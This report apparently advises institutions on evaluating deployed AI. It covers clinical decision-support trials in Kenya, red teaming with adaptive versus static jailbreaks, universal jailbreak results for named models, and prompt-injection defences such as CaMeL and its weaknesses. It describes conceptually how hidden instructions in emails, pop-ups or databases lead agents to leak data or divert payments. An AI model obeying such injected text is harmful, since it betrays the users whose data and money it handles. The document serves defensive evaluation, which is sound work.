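Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult that avoids some of these problems. It runs on GPT-4o and reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in, so nobody has to decide what to ask. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem. The clinician makes every decision but has to acknowledge a red warning before going on.

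*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had an AI support tool with 49 who did not, across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of 5,666 records without knowing which visits had used the tool. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The published figures imply that treatment errors were still very common, falling from about 57% of visits to 49%. Even when the tool's final rating of a diagnosis was green (no concerns), the reviewers found an error in about one case in five.

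OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its staff co-wrote it. When two reviewers judged the same record, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. Reviewers also saw only the written records, so clinicians who took better notes may have appeared to give better care.

In the first month of the study, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red warnings unresolved as the tool would have given to those without it. The reduction in treatment errors that month was 4%, too small to distinguish from zero. Penda then coached the clinicians with the tool, showed them how they compared with colleagues and appointed enthusiasts in each clinic. The share of their visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% for clinicians without the tool. Penda had also made the tool faster during the first month, so coaching may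 not explain all of the later improvement.

A randomised trial followed in 16 of Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned their 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, presumably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the other group.

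Reviewers again preferred the records written with the tool, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. They also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The reviewers judged the clinician's response to the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 of the warnings fell short of "mostly safe and appropriate", so in at least 634 of those cases the clinician had not fully followed sound advice.

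The Kenyan tool was therefore better at getting information into the model than at getting people to act on its answer. The hospital's assistant may have the opposite problem, because its staff receive a finished reply and the easiest thing to do is send it.

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre to which three of the trial's authors belong, calls the tool safe, as does the trial's abstract. Agweyu and colleagues are more careful in the article's discussion, where they warn that the trial was too small to detect rare serious harms and that observing no difference is not evidence of equal safety. They also describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time, since newer models are likely to perform better. Penda can easily put a newer model into the tool, but the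 trial's results would not automatically apply to that model.

### What a pilot can detect

Unlike a benchmark of the model's answers, a pilot measures what happens after people receive them. At Penda's clinics, the tool became slow when many clinicians used it at once, so its advice arrived too late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine. No exam questions would have revealed these problems. A randomised trial also shows whether patients do better with the tool than without it, which is the comparison the hospital's board needs.

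The hospital could begin as Penda did for its control group, by running the assistant and recording its drafts without showing them to staff. This would reveal technical faults and bad drafts without exposing patients to them. The hospital could then show the drafts to a randomly chosen half of its staff. Randomizing patients instead would be less informative, because a nurse who had learned from the drafts in the morning might write differently without them in the afternoon.

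Assigning staff to groups reduces how much information each patient provides, because one nurse's results tend to resemble each other, as do results on variants of one test question. The Kenyan trial had about 90 patients per clinician in the tool group. Even if the correlation between patients of the same clinician were 0.01, its 4,693 patients would provide about as much information as 2,500 independent ones.

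A trial of that size can detect a large change in a common outcome but not a modest change in an uncommon one. A trial needs about 10,800 independent patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.5%. Simulations based on the Kenyan results suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths.

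The harms that worry the hospital's board are much rarer. By the same calculation, distinguishing a rate of one harmful draft in 100,000 from one in 200,000 would take about 4.7 million messages in each group, or nearly five years of the hospital's mail. A pilot of a few months should therefore measure more frequent outcomes, such as how often staff correct a wrong draft, how often they introduce errors into a correct one, and whether patients understand the reply.

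## Attacking the system with opponents who adapt

The hospital's pilot would show how its assistant performs with people who want it to work. The benefits office also has to prepare for people who try to divert a payment by writing to its agent. It can test whether they would succeed by using red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail.

A supplier may report that nobody could break its system after specialists attacked it for a month, or after someone pasted in old prompts for an afternoon. In a static attack, the tester chooses the prompts before the test and doesn't change them. In an adaptive attack, the tester watches how the defence responds and revises the prompts to get round it. Fraudsters can do that too, so the office needs testers who adapt.

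### Planning the exercise

The threat model comes first because it determines which attacks count. The office's claim covers a skilled outsider who spends a month writing to it, so its testers should attack through the mail. They needn't try to guess a caseworker's password, because the office's ordinary security team handles that.

When OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could be made to help with hacking, it focused on universal jailbreaks and worried less about those that work for a single task. OpenAI argues that a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so the effort required would grow exponentially if the attacker needed a new jailbreak each time. Whether it grows that fast depends on what happens after a message is blocked. Suppose the filters stop four in five harmful messages and an attack needs ten to get through. If one block ends the attempt, perhaps because the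 company closes the account, the attacker succeeds about once in 10 million attempts (0.2^10). If he can rephrase and try again, he needs only about 50 messages on average. A test of such a system should include account closures, or the testers should state that they left them out.

The next decision is how much access to give the testers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect the whole model, attackers who see the probabilities of its possible outputs, and attackers who see only its answers. The fraudster would see little more than the agent's replies. Testers should usually get more than that, because their month of work has to stand in for years of exposure, and because security engineers assume that attackers will eventually learn how a defence works. OpenAI showed Sol's outside testers the live verdicts of its filters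 and the written reasoning of its automated monitor, which no real attacker could see. If testers can't break the system even with that much help, the result is stronger evidence that it is robust, but a successful attack is harder to interpret because an outsider might have needed far longer to find the same weakness.

The attackers should include people as well as software. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, including those where static attacks had never worked. Automated searches can be slow and hard to get right. One well-known algorithm makes 256,000 queries to tune a string of 20 tokens. The office should also recruit someone who understands benefit fraud, because writing a convincing letter about a change of bank may require more knowledge of the rules than of language models.

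The budget should cover hours, messages, accounts and computing power, and should at least match the attacker's resources in the threat model. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result, should be read with this budget in mind. At 1% per message, a fraudster who sends the 10,000 messages allowed for in the office's claim can expect about 100 successes. The office should therefore report both the rate and whether any team achieved its goal within the budget.

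Before the attack starts, the office must also define a successful attack in terms it can check. It could give the agent a copy of the database and count the records changed without authority. It should also record near misses. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used logs to record whether a web-browsing agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it, and completed the harmful action. Such a record shows the stage at which each defence took effect.

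Success is harder to define for a chatbot, because a jailbroken answer may be useless. OpenAI checked whether answers remained useful under the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found. In a hacking test with blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability.

The last step is to fix what the testers found and test again. OpenAI's automated jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks against the initial safeguards and on none after engineers strengthened them. Replaying an old attack shows only that the repair stops that attack, so the testers also need time to try new attacks on the repaired system, knowing what has changed. They should also attack a deliberately weakened copy to check that their methods can find a weakness.

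### What static attacks miss

Static tests are popular because they are cheap and anyone can run the same prompts on every system. But developers can patch their systems against widely circulated prompts, and researchers can tune a defence until it stops every attack on a published list.

Nasr and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. Each of the researchers' attacks ran in a loop in which a person or a program proposed some prompts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best ones to write the next batch. Against most of the defences, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

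Two of the defences change the text that the model reads. One uses markers to separate trusted text from outside material, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model keeps following it. Static attacks from a standard test succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. People in the competition produced 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

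In a third defence, an algorithm wrote the protective instructions, using earlier attacks as practice. Adaptive methods beat it 96% and 98% of the time. Across these three defences, the researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence and the kinds that worked without it. The defences had blocked particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

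These percentages don't predict how often real criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, and they didn't measure the resources needed to break it. They also tested each defence separately, whereas a commercial product usually combines several. Still, a supplier can't prove robustness with a 1% attack success rate on a static test if adaptive attacks succeed 95% of the time.

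Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in November 2026 with web agents. Their attacks used pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices but led the agent to enter a password, grant a permission or download a file. In the adaptive version, a program that had information about how the defence worked got up to ten tries at each page. Averaged over the defences, it succeeded 92% of the time, both with agents that receive only an image of the page and with agents that also receive a list of its buttons and links.

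Adaptation explains less of that average than it seems to. The fixed pop-ups already succeeded 78% of the time against the image-only agents and 81% against the others, because most of the defences barely worked from the start. Adaptation mattered most against defences that had looked good. A detector called SnapGuard let through 16% of the fixed attacks on agents that received the list, but 81% of the adaptive ones. Nearly all its alarms on the fixed pages had come from a check of the page's visual complexity, which an attacker can change.

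The agents in this study ran on a small open model with 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to leading commercial agents. But the weakness is probably not limited to that model, since pages tuned against it also worked on two others without changes.

The distinction also matters when reading a developer's own figures. OpenAI tests its models on known prompt injections hidden in material from connected services, such as a user's email. GPT-5.1 resisted 65% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them when the score is rounded to three decimal places. On a harder set of attacks aimed at web searches and other tools, resistance rose from 42% to 91%. This is progress against known attacks. In August 2026 OpenAI added a test that uses GPT-Red, a model it had trained to invent new attacks by playing against a defender. The benefits office would learn more from that kind of test if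 the attacks resembled the letters it receives.

### Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

In mid-2026, two organisations tested Sol's safeguards and reached apparently opposite conclusions. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found no universal jailbreak, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks in every round.

FAR.AI wanted a minimum standard that any responsible developer could meet. Its staff collected 67 static techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code and online forums, as *AI Security Leaderboard* describes. These are general ways of framing a request, disguising its text, adding false context or following up on a reply. The staff combined them at random to make 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced attacker specified 500 more.

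They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per subject. Those that worked at least half the time went on to 24 different requests, and those that again worked at least half the time went on to all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one subject.

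| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The results still reflect badly on Grok and Gemini, because the techniques were largely public and two competitors' models withstood them. More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations also worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok.

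The clean results for Sol and Fable are weaker evidence. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations means that up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work. With more than 100 million valid combinations, that could be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The automated grader also missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified in a sample of answers. If its misses were evenly spread, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to be recorded as working on 75%. The grader wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high.

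FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, because searching for attacks that work on each live model would have been too expensive at this scale. It acknowledges that meeting its standard doesn't guarantee security.

AISI's testers did adapt their attacks, and they could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning and the filters' live results. In every round up to the model's launch in July, they found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI's own system card confirms these findings, which makes them hard to dismiss because the company had an incentive to publish a better result.

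OpenAI replied that it had worked before launch to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, and that it would keep testing with the institute. AISI expects further red teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

Both results can be right because the tests differed. FAR.AI tried fixed attacks on the launched product, in conversations where the model had no tools. AISI developed new attacks with inside information, before OpenAI had finished its fixes, and some of its tasks required the model to act over many steps. Together, the results suggest that Sol would stop someone who copies techniques from the internet but might not stop a specialist team. They don't show how long such a team would take without the inside information, which is what the operator of a public chatbot needs to know. The benefits office would learn little from either result, because both concern users who want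 forbidden help, while the office's main danger is a letter from a third party.

### How many hours an attack takes

Specialists usually find some way in, so it is more useful to measure how long they need. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed ten minutes to get the older one to answer requests about biological misuse. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new technique. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

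The roughly fortyfold increase shows that added safeguards can make an attack take much more effort. But it was measured on two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found that other subjects were often much easier to attack, and that basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker says that the latest models from some providers take about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others take about five hours. Buying a more capable model doesn't solve the problem. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack.

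Later results don't continue the upward trend. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in 2026. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute again often needed only hours. These figures concern hacking, not biology, and the testers' access may have differed, so they don't show that safeguards have stopped improving. A buyer should ask for times on the same subject, with the same access, for successive versions of the product.

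Suppose the operator of the public chatbot pays experts to attack it for 1,000 hours and they find no universal jailbreak. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the probability of finding nothing in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the rate of success per hour. By the rule of three, the operator can then rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 per 1,000 hours.

At that rate, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding when e^(−*λt*) = 0.5, so *t* = (ln 2)/*λ*, or 231 hours, which is about six weeks of full-time work. The test therefore hasn't shown that a successful attack would probably take 1,000 hours. To rule out a 50% chance of success for an attacker who spends 1,000 hours, the operator would need about 4,300 hours of testing without a successful attack.

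The constant rate is doubtful. Attackers learn, so their chances may be poor while they work out how the filters behave and much better afterwards. A thousand people who spend an hour each might never get past that first stage. A team can also run out of ideas, in which case its last 500 hours provide much less evidence than its first 500. Either pattern would make the 1,000 hours weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. Inside access makes them stronger evidence, because it gives the testers a head start that real attackers lack.

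Hours of different kinds of testing are not comparable either. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 graphics-processor hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, and the best one it found succeeded on 10% of the tasks. AISI's human testers found more serious ones within hours. Once someone publishes a technique, the next attacker may need only minutes, as AISI did with the older of the two systems it tested. The operator should therefore record who the testers were, how they divided their hours and whether they were still finding new leads when they stopped.

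The benefits office can avoid assuming a constant rate by counting each team as one trial. Its claim requires two independent teams to each spend a month trying to break the agent and fail. If a team of that quality has a chance *p* of succeeding, both fail with probability (1 − *p*)². This falls to 5% when *p* is 78%, so two failures can't exclude a 78% chance that a third team would succeed. Five failures would lower the limit to 45%. These limits apply to teams that have seen the agent's instructions. A fraudster who hasn't would presumably do worse, but nobody can calculate by how much. The office should treat two failed attacks as a minimum requirement and still check changes of bank details as if a third team might succeed.

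### Filters and the requests they wrongly block

AISI attributes part of the improvement in biology to additional filters, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trains these filters on examples generated from a written list of what the model may and may not help with. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak that worked on most of the test questions, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

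Anthropic then built a more usable version, with a less strict filter than the one tested for 3,000 hours. The new version increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 4.4% success rate that Kumari cites for jailbreak prompts comes from this version. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration in February 2025, several participants got through all eight levels within days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

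*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a newer filter design that also uses the model's internal signals. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and people spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it. A month after the paper appeared, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Even the strongest filters therefore need regular testing with new attack methods.

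A filter that wrongly blocked 0.38% of the hospital's 2 million messages a year would still stop 7,600, and one that wrongly blocked 0.05% would stop 1,000. Both rates come from Anthropic's general traffic. The hospital's rate could well be higher, because patients have ordinary reasons to ask about overdoses, poisons and infections. The hospital should test any filter on its own messages before relying on a published rate.

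Stricter filters also leave gaps. OpenAI's monitoring for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biological examples and 80.6% of the cyber examples in a deliberately difficult test set. OpenAI says its safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models. Users can retry a wrongly blocked request on a less capable model, but that won't help a security team that needs the stronger one.

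Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector on their own attack pages, and it went from missing nearly all the attacks to stopping every one. But its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 39% for agents that see only an image of the page, and to 77% for the others. The perfect score is also a static result, because the researchers compared it with the detector's earlier score on fixed attacks and reported no new adaptive attack on the retrained version. If the benefits office bought a detector like this, the office would delay a large share of honest claimants' letters and still not know whether a fraudster could get past the detector.

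## Limiting harm by design and by mathematical proof

Instead of trying to recognise every malicious letter, the benefits office can limit what its agent is able to do after reading one. It first needs a list of everything the agent can read, change and send. An invented list might look like this:

| Permission | What a successful attack could do | Limit enforced outside the model | What the office gives up |
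|---|---|---|---|
| Read any claimant's record | Collect other people's details | Ordinary software opens only the record matched to the letter | The agent can't spot linked claims |
| Change a bank account | Divert payments | The database refuses, and an official enters the change | Staff time on every change |
| Change a postal or email address | Redirect letters and password resets | The change waits for confirmation through the old contact details | Speed |
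| Send email to anyone | Pass records to a stranger | Replies go only to the address on file before the letter arrived | Quick replies to people who have moved |

The agent logs in to the database with its own account, and an administrator can set that account so that the database rejects any change to bank details. Even if a fraudster completely fooled the model and it issued the command, the change would not happen. No wording in the letter can alter this, because the database doesn't use the letter when it checks the account's permissions.

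The office still has to look for other routes to the same harm. If the agent can change email addresses, a fraudster could get it to replace a claimant's address with his own. He could then reset the claimant's password, log in to the claimants' website and change the bank account himself. If the agent drafts the change for an official to approve, the protection depends on how well the official checks it.

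Testing a permission takes much less work than a month of red teaming. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted malicious commands directly into an agent's actions, as if the model had already been fooled. One of the attacks, which tried to remove a user, failed even without the defence, so blocking it was no evidence that the defence worked. The office should therefore send the forbidden command from the agent's account twice on a test copy of the database, once with the permission on, to confirm that the command works, and once with it off, to check that the command is blocked.

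Willison (2026), the programmer who named prompt injection, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft. The office's agent has to read both letters and records, so sending is the easiest to restrict. If replies go only to the address already on file, a fraudster who writes in a claimant's name receives nothing.

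### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Some agents are useless without a dangerous permission. For example, an assistant that answers email must be able to send it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) summarises a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere on designs that let an agent keep such tools but prevent it from carrying out arbitrary tasks. Many of the recent designs build on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model without tools reads that text instead.

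This stops an email from adding a step to the plan, but not from corrupting the data the plan uses. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes, text hidden in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The plan would then run as written and send the document to the attacker.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, is meant to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

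1. The privileged model sees only this request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language, with one line to fetch the email, one to extract the address and one to send the reminder.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a label that records where the text came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts nothing except an email address at this point.
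4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy written in ordinary code, such as "send only to trusted recipients". If Bob's address isn't on the trusted list, it asks the user or refuses.

If the email also contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the order may fool the quarantined model, but the program has no forwarding step and the model can't add one. At most, the model can return the wrong address, which the policy should catch. *SPA* (2026), a paper on a later design, distinguishes the labels' two purposes as confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality labels keep sensitive data from people who aren't allowed to see it, and integrity labels keep untrustworthy data from influencing important actions.

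CaMeL fits the benefits office less well than a personal assistant. Bob's address might already be in the user's contacts, but a claimant's new bank account number nearly always arrives in a letter, which is untrusted. A policy that accepts account numbers only from trusted sources would block every honest change along with the fraudulent ones. The office needs some way to verify the account number, such as calling the phone number on file, and the payment's security then depends on that check.

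### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

All the published measurements show that agents complete fewer harmless tasks with CaMeL, but the size of the loss varies widely. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares results on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. An agent running on GPT-4o completed 83.0% of the harmless tasks without a defence and 53.6% with CaMeL. The second figure comes from CaMeL's inventors, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce it. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the researchers' own system.

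*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss from separating the two models, with the policies switched off. On a set of industrial tasks, success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The privileged model has to write its whole program before seeing any data, and stronger models seem to do this better.

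The policies also make CaMeL less useful. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Turning on the policies roughly halved its success rate, to 37.5%, because they made many of the tasks impossible. No attacks succeeded with the policies on, compared with a few when they were off. A supplier could mislead a buyer by quoting usefulness from one configuration and security from the other, so the buyer should ask for both figures from the same one.

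Garby and colleagues also found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack needed a step that the agent's program would normally never contain. For example, a fraudster can't easily make a payment through a program that only summarises past transactions. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that the labels and policies work, unless the supplier reports the other 47 combinations separately.

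### What CaMeL proves, and its 2026 successors

CaMeL's central guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which actions the agent's program can contain. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but can't add a new one. The guarantee depends on a trustworthy request and a correct interpreter, but not on the quarantined model's ability to resist attacks. It doesn't cover the data that those actions use, so stopping an email to a swapped address also requires a correctly written policy. The paper that introduced CaMeL says that prompt injection is not fully solved, and warns that users would have to maintain the policies and might start approving every request out of fatigue.

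Garby and colleagues found leaks in how CaMeL tracks secrets. In a simplified version of one, a program marks a customer as rich and removes the mark only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the removal, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret. An email that depends on the mark can then reveal that the customer is rich. Another leak occurs when ordinary code outside the interpreter retries a blocked program. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

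Proof-checking software has verified a proof about their own system, and the proof covers the interpreter that actually runs the agent. It guarantees, roughly, that secret data can influence public results only through whether the program finishes, and it limits the influence of untrusted data on trusted results in a similar way. Programs can make an explicit exception and treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted, which some banking tasks require. The agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked it to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file. The benefits office would face the same problem with a forged letter asking for a change of bank account. Separating data from instructions can't detect this fraud, because the agent would be handling the letter as the office wants such letters handled.

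CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second sent messages and a third coordinated them, all protected by CaMeL. The coordinator copied text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database then made the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outsider. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. These were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection, so multi-CaMeL's design is a stronger argument for it than its 0% rate.

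*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks the privileged model's program before it runs. The software maps every path the program could take and tests each one against formal rules. The benefits office could use a rule that any path that changes a bank account must first include a confirmation call. If a path breaks the rule, the software reports that path to the model, which rewrites the program. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

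Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. A tool called "send email" has a clear meaning, but a click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with a branch for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading unprotected ones. An attacker could still draw a fake cookie notice to make the agent follow a legitimate branch of its plan and click the attacker's link. The researchers call this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, a defence that checks the requests the computer sends out. How to check the meaning of free text and how to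 protect values that never appear in such a request are still unsolved problems for COBRA.

### Proofs that a small change can't alter the answer

CaMeL limits what happens after a model has been fooled. Certified robustness is a proof that no change from a defined set can alter the outcome for a particular input.

The best-known method comes from image recognition. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take an image, make many copies, add random noise to every pixel of each copy and let an ordinary classifier label them all. The most common label is the answer. If *p*ᴀ is the probability of that label and *p*ʙ the probability of the runner-up, no change to the image smaller than *R* can alter the answer, where

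*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*ᴀ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ʙ)).

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.09. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The proof applies to any classifier. It works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one and most of the votes stay the same. If there are only two labels and the change has size *d*, the winning label keeps at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*ᴀ) − *d*/*σ*) of the votes, where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹. This share stays above half as long as *d* is less than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*ᴀ), the same limit the formula gives when *p*ʙ = 1 − *p*ᴀ.

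Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and 3,000 noisy copies all get the same label. By the rule of three, *p*ᴀ is at least 0.999 with 95% confidence, so *R* is about 1.5. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or alter 1,000 pixels by about 3% each, so a radius of 1.5 covers many alterations that a person would hardly notice, but not a sticker over half the picture.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, one of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers labelled 67% of images correctly, and for 49% it was both correct and certified against changes smaller than 0.5. For changes up to 3.0, the best classifier was both correct and certified on 12% of images, and its ordinary accuracy was only 44%. Wrong answers can also be certified, because a certificate shows only that an answer is stable.

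### Why language is harder to certify

Slightly changing every pixel in a photograph doesn't change its subject, but in a message to a hospital, one extra zero turns 5 mg into 50 mg. Adding the word "not" can reverse which advice is right, while a complete rewording may change nothing that matters. The number of changed characters or words therefore doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "means the same" to use instead.

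Researchers instead certify sets of changes they can define exactly, such as replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list or making no more than a certain number of edits. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to language models and draws on certificates of both kinds. These proofs suit a system that chooses from a few labels, such as one that sorts the office's letters into address changes, bank changes and questions.

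A certificate for a written reply is harder to obtain. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which covers tampering with training data, explains that changing one token affects all the tokens after it. Certificates designed for classifiers would also count a harmless change in the first word of a reply as a failure. The hospital needs to know whether the advice is still safe, which takes a clinician's judgement.

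*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a text certificate against jailbreaks in which an attacker adds a string of up to *d* tokens to the end of a harmful request. The program deletes tokens from the end one at a time and runs a filter on every shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the program blocks the whole request. One of the versions must be the original request without the attacker's string, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the program blocks it whichever such string the attacker added.

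For a string of up to 20 tokens, this takes 21 checks. If the attacker can insert just three tokens anywhere in a message that ends up 100 tokens long, it takes 166,751. More checks also produce more false alarms, so a filter that wrongly flags 0.05% of texts could block up to about 1% of harmless requests after 21 checks. The proof doesn't apply to an attacker who rewrites the request, which is how many jailbreaks work.

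### Arguments that filtering can never be complete

Several theorists argue that no amount of training or filtering can make a general-purpose chatbot completely safe. Wolf, Wies and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one, with a small weight *α* on the second. Each sentence in a prompt that sounds more like the badly behaved writer than the well-behaved one makes the model more likely to continue in the bad style. If each such sentence multiplies the odds of the badly behaved writer by e^*β*, the two writers become equally likely after about ln(1/*α*)/*β* sentences.

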